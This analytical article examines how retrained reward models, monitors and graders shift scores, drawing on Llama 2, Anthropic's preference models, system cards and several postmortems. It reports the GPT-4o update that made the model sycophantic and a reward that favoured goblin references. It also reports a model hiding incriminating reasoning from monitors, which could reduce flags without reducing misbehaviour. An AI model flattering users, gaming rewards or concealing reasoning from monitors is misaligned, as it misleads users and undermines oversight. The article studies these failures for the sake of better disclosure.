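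The gradual shift in the mean is not obviously an advantage. In the earlier example of a safety monitor with a fixed threshold, a drop of 0.5 points cut recall from 75% to 57%. If that drop were spread over five replacements, recall would fall to 72%, 68%, 64%, 61% and then the same 57%, and each step would be easy to miss. Changes in how the ensemble ranks responses are also spread over the replacements. For example, if the old members put one response ahead by one point and the new members put the other ahead by two, the ensemble's choice switches at the second replacement.

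An ensemble does reduce score changes caused by chance, but the reduction comes from its size rather than from gradual replacement. Suppose chance alone gives each training run an offset with a standard deviation of 2 points. Replacing a single reward model then changes its scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 2.8. For the mean of five members, the standard deviation is 1.3 once all five have been replaced, whether that takes one day or five months. It is about 0.6 when only one member is replaced.

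One practical benefit of gradual replacement is that the team can use live traffic to compare each new member with the four still running, and correct its offset and scale before its scores count. The team should estimate the correction from the same frozen anchor set each time, because small errors add up if each new member is linked to the current ensemble. The team can replace members in any order if it makes this correction. Otherwise, a single switch on a known date is better, because one sudden break in a chart is easier to find and correct than five small ones.

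## What AI companies have disclosed about reward model updates and regressions

AI companies' public documents mention reward model retraining mostly in passing. Two of the most detailed accounts, from Meta and Anthropic, are several years old. Recent documents contain more about evaluations and failed updates than about how companies keep reward scores comparable.

### Meta's reward models for Llama 2

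In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta describes collecting about 1.4 million human comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the data grew, Meta trained better reward models and five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each new round, it gathered comparisons of the latest policies' responses to keep the reward models accurate on those responses.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness ($R_h$) and safety ($R_s$), and used a cutoff to decide which score counted:

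$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if prompt } x \text{ is tagged as risky or } R_s(x,y)<0.15,\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 cutoff were unsafe, and 55% of all unsafe responses scored below it. Meta's safety scores run from 0 to 1 because Meta passed the raw scores through the logistic function, so 0.15 corresponds to a raw score of −1.73. If a retrained safety model had raised every raw score by one point, only responses that the old version scored below 0.06 would have fallen below the same cutoff.

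Meta reports one cutoff for Llama 2 and does not say whether it chose a new one after retraining the safety reward model. Meta may have used the cutoff for only the last version or two, because it belongs to a reinforcement learning stage added around RLHF-V4. Llama 2 is therefore not evidence that a fixed cutoff still works after repeated retraining.

An experiment in the appendix shows how much the effect of a score cutoff can depend on how the reward model is trained. Meta added a term to the safety model's loss that trained it to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. Accuracy on pairs of responses rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Meta doesn't report how many safe responses also scored below 0.5, so some of the gain could come from lower scores for all responses.

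Meta saw a similar effect when it added a margin to the helpfulness model's loss. Average accuracy rose by at most half a point, but the scores moved towards the two extremes. Meta recommended more work on calibrating rewards because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts in scores.

Meta standardised the combined scores before using them in reinforcement learning. This removes an offset or scale shared by both models, but not a mismatch between them. Suppose two responses to an untagged prompt have safety scores of 0.14 and 0.16. The first response's reward is its safety score of 0.14, while the second's is its helpfulness score, which might be 0.10. The slightly less safe response then gets the higher reward, and standardising doesn't reverse the order. Such cases would be more common if a retrained helpfulness model gave lower scores.

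#### How Meta tracked progress

In each training round, Meta compared candidate policies by their scores from the latest reward models, then had people evaluate the major policy versions. It also found that when people rated responses individually on a seven-point scale, the responses they rated higher received higher reward scores on average. This supports comparing one reward model version's scores across prompts, but does not show that the next version would score the same responses at the same level.

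Meta tracked progress across versions by win rates against ChatGPT, judged by its own reward models and separately by GPT-4. In the next batch of comparisons, it also had people directly compare responses from the old and new policies. Offsets don't affect win rates or direct comparisons, although Meta gives other reasons for these choices, such as that its own reward models might favour Llama 2.

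Although scores were rising, RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, which Meta noticed by reading the outputs. Meta had trained RLHF-V3 only on responses from RLHF-V2, so for later versions it included the best responses from all earlier rounds. Meta doesn't say whether it rescored the older responses with its current reward model.

### Anthropic's preference models and the Elo scale

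*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models, which it calls "preference models." For about five weeks, Anthropic updated its policies roughly weekly and collected comparisons of their responses. In each round, it mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, then trained new preference models and policies.

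Anthropic reported progress in Elo points, a scale best known from chess. On this scale, a policy with a lead of $\Delta E$ points wins a comparison with probability $1/(1+10^{-\Delta E/400})$. The Bradley-Terry model gives a response with a score lead of $\Delta r$ a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\Delta r})$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\Delta E=\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\Delta r\approx 174\,\Delta r.$$

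A lead of one reward point corresponds to 174 Elo points, as long as the scale stays the same. If a retrained preference model made all score gaps 50% larger, this conversion would show a true lead of 100 Elo points as 150.

Anthropic checked the scale of its preference models' scores by comparing predicted choices with people's actual choices. Models trained only on helpfulness data predicted those choices accurately, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that their score gaps were too small. Changing the data mix alone was therefore enough to change how a score gap translates into the likelihood that people prefer one response over another.

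Anthropic based the Elo scores it reported for its policies on crowdworkers' choices, so retraining a preference model could not directly change them. The policies improved, but their Elo scores did not match the preference models' predictions. Human-based scores also have comparability problems. Anthropic found smaller Elo gaps than in its previous paper, mainly because it had changed how the policies generated text, but perhaps also because the crowdworkers or their expectations had changed.

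In one analysis, Anthropic measured how the accuracy of several preference models fell when both responses in a pair scored above a cutoff. To use the same cutoff for every model, it added an offset to each model's scores so that they all had the same average on the test data. This is mean equating, used here for a research chart rather than a product threshold.

### Comparisons between releases in recent documents

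Companies now publish a system card or model card with most major models, describing the tests they ran. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare the safety scores with those in earlier cards. It includes scores for some earlier models in the same tables to allow a comparison.

Readers can use these tables to compare models, but not to tell how much a grader has changed. The scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models, which may differ from the ones tested at launch. If an earlier model's score differs from the one in its own card, the cause could be a change in the grader, the test set or the model.

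OpenAI's safety overview also lists "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the areas it improved for Astra, without describing the change. According to the card's change log, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on September 22, 2026, because it had misconfigured the test. The same day, it added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests.

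Two models can be hard to compare even when the same monitor checks both. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour being harder to detect.

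Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives a similar warning. Google had refined its automated safety evaluations to reduce false positives and negatives, and the card says the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The changes it reports are small, such as −0.33% for safety on prompts with images. Readers can't add up the changes from successive cards to get a long-term trend, because each may come from a different version of the evaluation. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, with results from July 2025, carries a similar warning about capability benchmarks.

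Published scores can change within a day. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's launch post first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that afternoon the rates were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day they were back to the original values. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's in the original figures and nearly five times Astra's in the changed ones.

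OpenAI told Forlini that results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model checkpoint, the surrounding software and the test run. It did not mention a change of grader. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gave few details about the hallucination test and omitted even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI called on companies to report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

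### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published a detailed account of a reward change that went wrong. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

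Offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. It began a full rollback on April 28.

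The A/B tests were a weak check on this update because their metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn better ratings was likely to do well on those metrics whether or not it was sycophantic.

OpenAI reported that it changed the mix of rewards and that its metrics missed the effect. It didn't report an offset or scale error, or say that it had retrained the model behind the primary signal. A scale error could produce the same symptom, because shrinking the gaps between one reward's scores reduces that reward's influence on a weighted sum. But adding a new reward can also dilute the old ones, even when every scale is correct. OpenAI didn't publish the weights or the spread of each signal's scores, so outsiders can't calculate how much each signal mattered.

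### Later postmortems

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins to a single reward. Its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, almost 80 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT produced without it.

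To find the cause, OpenAI compared the scores of training responses to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. An offset cannot explain this preference, because OpenAI compared scores within each task. Use of the words also spread to responses without that personality, and OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written responses as training data reinforced it. The company removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

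Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in its coding tool, Claude Code, to three causes unrelated to reward: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce users' complaints at first, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop from the instruction about length. A decline in quality after an update is therefore weak evidence of a training fault, even when the usual metrics don't detect the decline.

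The table classifies these cases by cause.

| Case | What went wrong | Cause | How the company noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V3 of Llama 2 | Worse rhyming poems | Training only on the previous version's responses | Reading the outputs |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Sycophancy | A changed mix of rewards, combined with other changes | Early use and feedback after release |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Unwanted references to creatures | A reward that favoured certain words | Complaints from users and staff |
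| Claude Code, 2026 | Lower quality and forgetfulness | Product settings, a software bug and an instruction | Complaints from users |
| HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra | Wrong published scores | A misconfigured evaluation | Not stated |

None of these accounts describes a failure caused by scores that weren't comparable between two versions of a reward model. The closest evidence is about classifiers. OpenAI warns users of its moderation service that they may need to recalibrate custom thresholds, and outside researchers found that updates to the Perspective API had changed published toxicity results.

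### Why there are no published cases

Such failures may be rare, or teams may catch them before release. This is plausible for reinforcement learning because the usual methods cancel many reward offsets, and some also cancel a change of scale. Meta standardised its rewards before using them and had people evaluate its major model versions. A scale error between several rewards could still get through, but it would probably change the model's behaviour in ways users could see.

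Failures in monitors and data filters are harder to notice than the flattery and the goblins, which users and employees noticed by reading the responses. A monitor that becomes too lenient only produces fewer alerts, and a filter that selects slightly worse data produces a slightly worse model, with no obvious sign of the cause. Companies may therefore have had such failures without discovering them.

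AI companies may have found failures that they did not publish. OpenAI admits that it did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes lacked detail. Researchers found the changes in Perspective only because they could rescore public text. People outside a company can't do this with its private reward model.

Three postmortems about released products are too few to show that the problem is rare. Even if incomparable scores caused a fifth of the failures that companies publish, three chosen at random would include no such case about 51% of the time. The lack of published cases is some evidence that score offsets seldom ruin reinforcement learning, because a ruined model would be hard to hide. It is almost no evidence about monitors, filters or internal charts, because their failures would probably not become public.

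### What companies would need to disclose

A company could start by disclosing each scorer's version number and date, and what changed in its training data, base model or instructions. To show whether the change mattered, the company would also have to score the same responses with the old and new versions. Which figures are useful depends on how the company uses the scores.

| Use | Figures to publish for both versions |
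|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with several rewards | Each reward's weight and the typical spread of its scores within a prompt |
| Safety threshold | The threshold and the rule for choosing it, the alert rate on the same traffic, and recall on the same labelled cases |
| Data filter | The share of one pool that each version keeps, and the overlap between the two selections |
| Progress chart or system card | Average scores for the same stored responses |

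The last row would fill the gap in OpenAI's comparison tables. OpenAI could use both the old and new graders to score the same stored responses from an earlier model, then publish the difference in scores without releasing the responses or the graders.

In a postmortem, OpenAI could test the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy by taking pairs of sycophantic and balanced answers to the same prompts and reporting each reward signal's score gap before and after the update. If the primary signal's gaps had stayed the same while the new signal favoured the sycophantic answers, the likely cause would be the changed mix of signals. A change in the primary signal's scale would be the likely cause if its gaps had shrunk by a similar factor on all kinds of pairs.

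Companies would also have to report the reward model updates that caused no trouble before anyone could estimate how often updates fail. Ten published failures could come from twenty updates or from a thousand.
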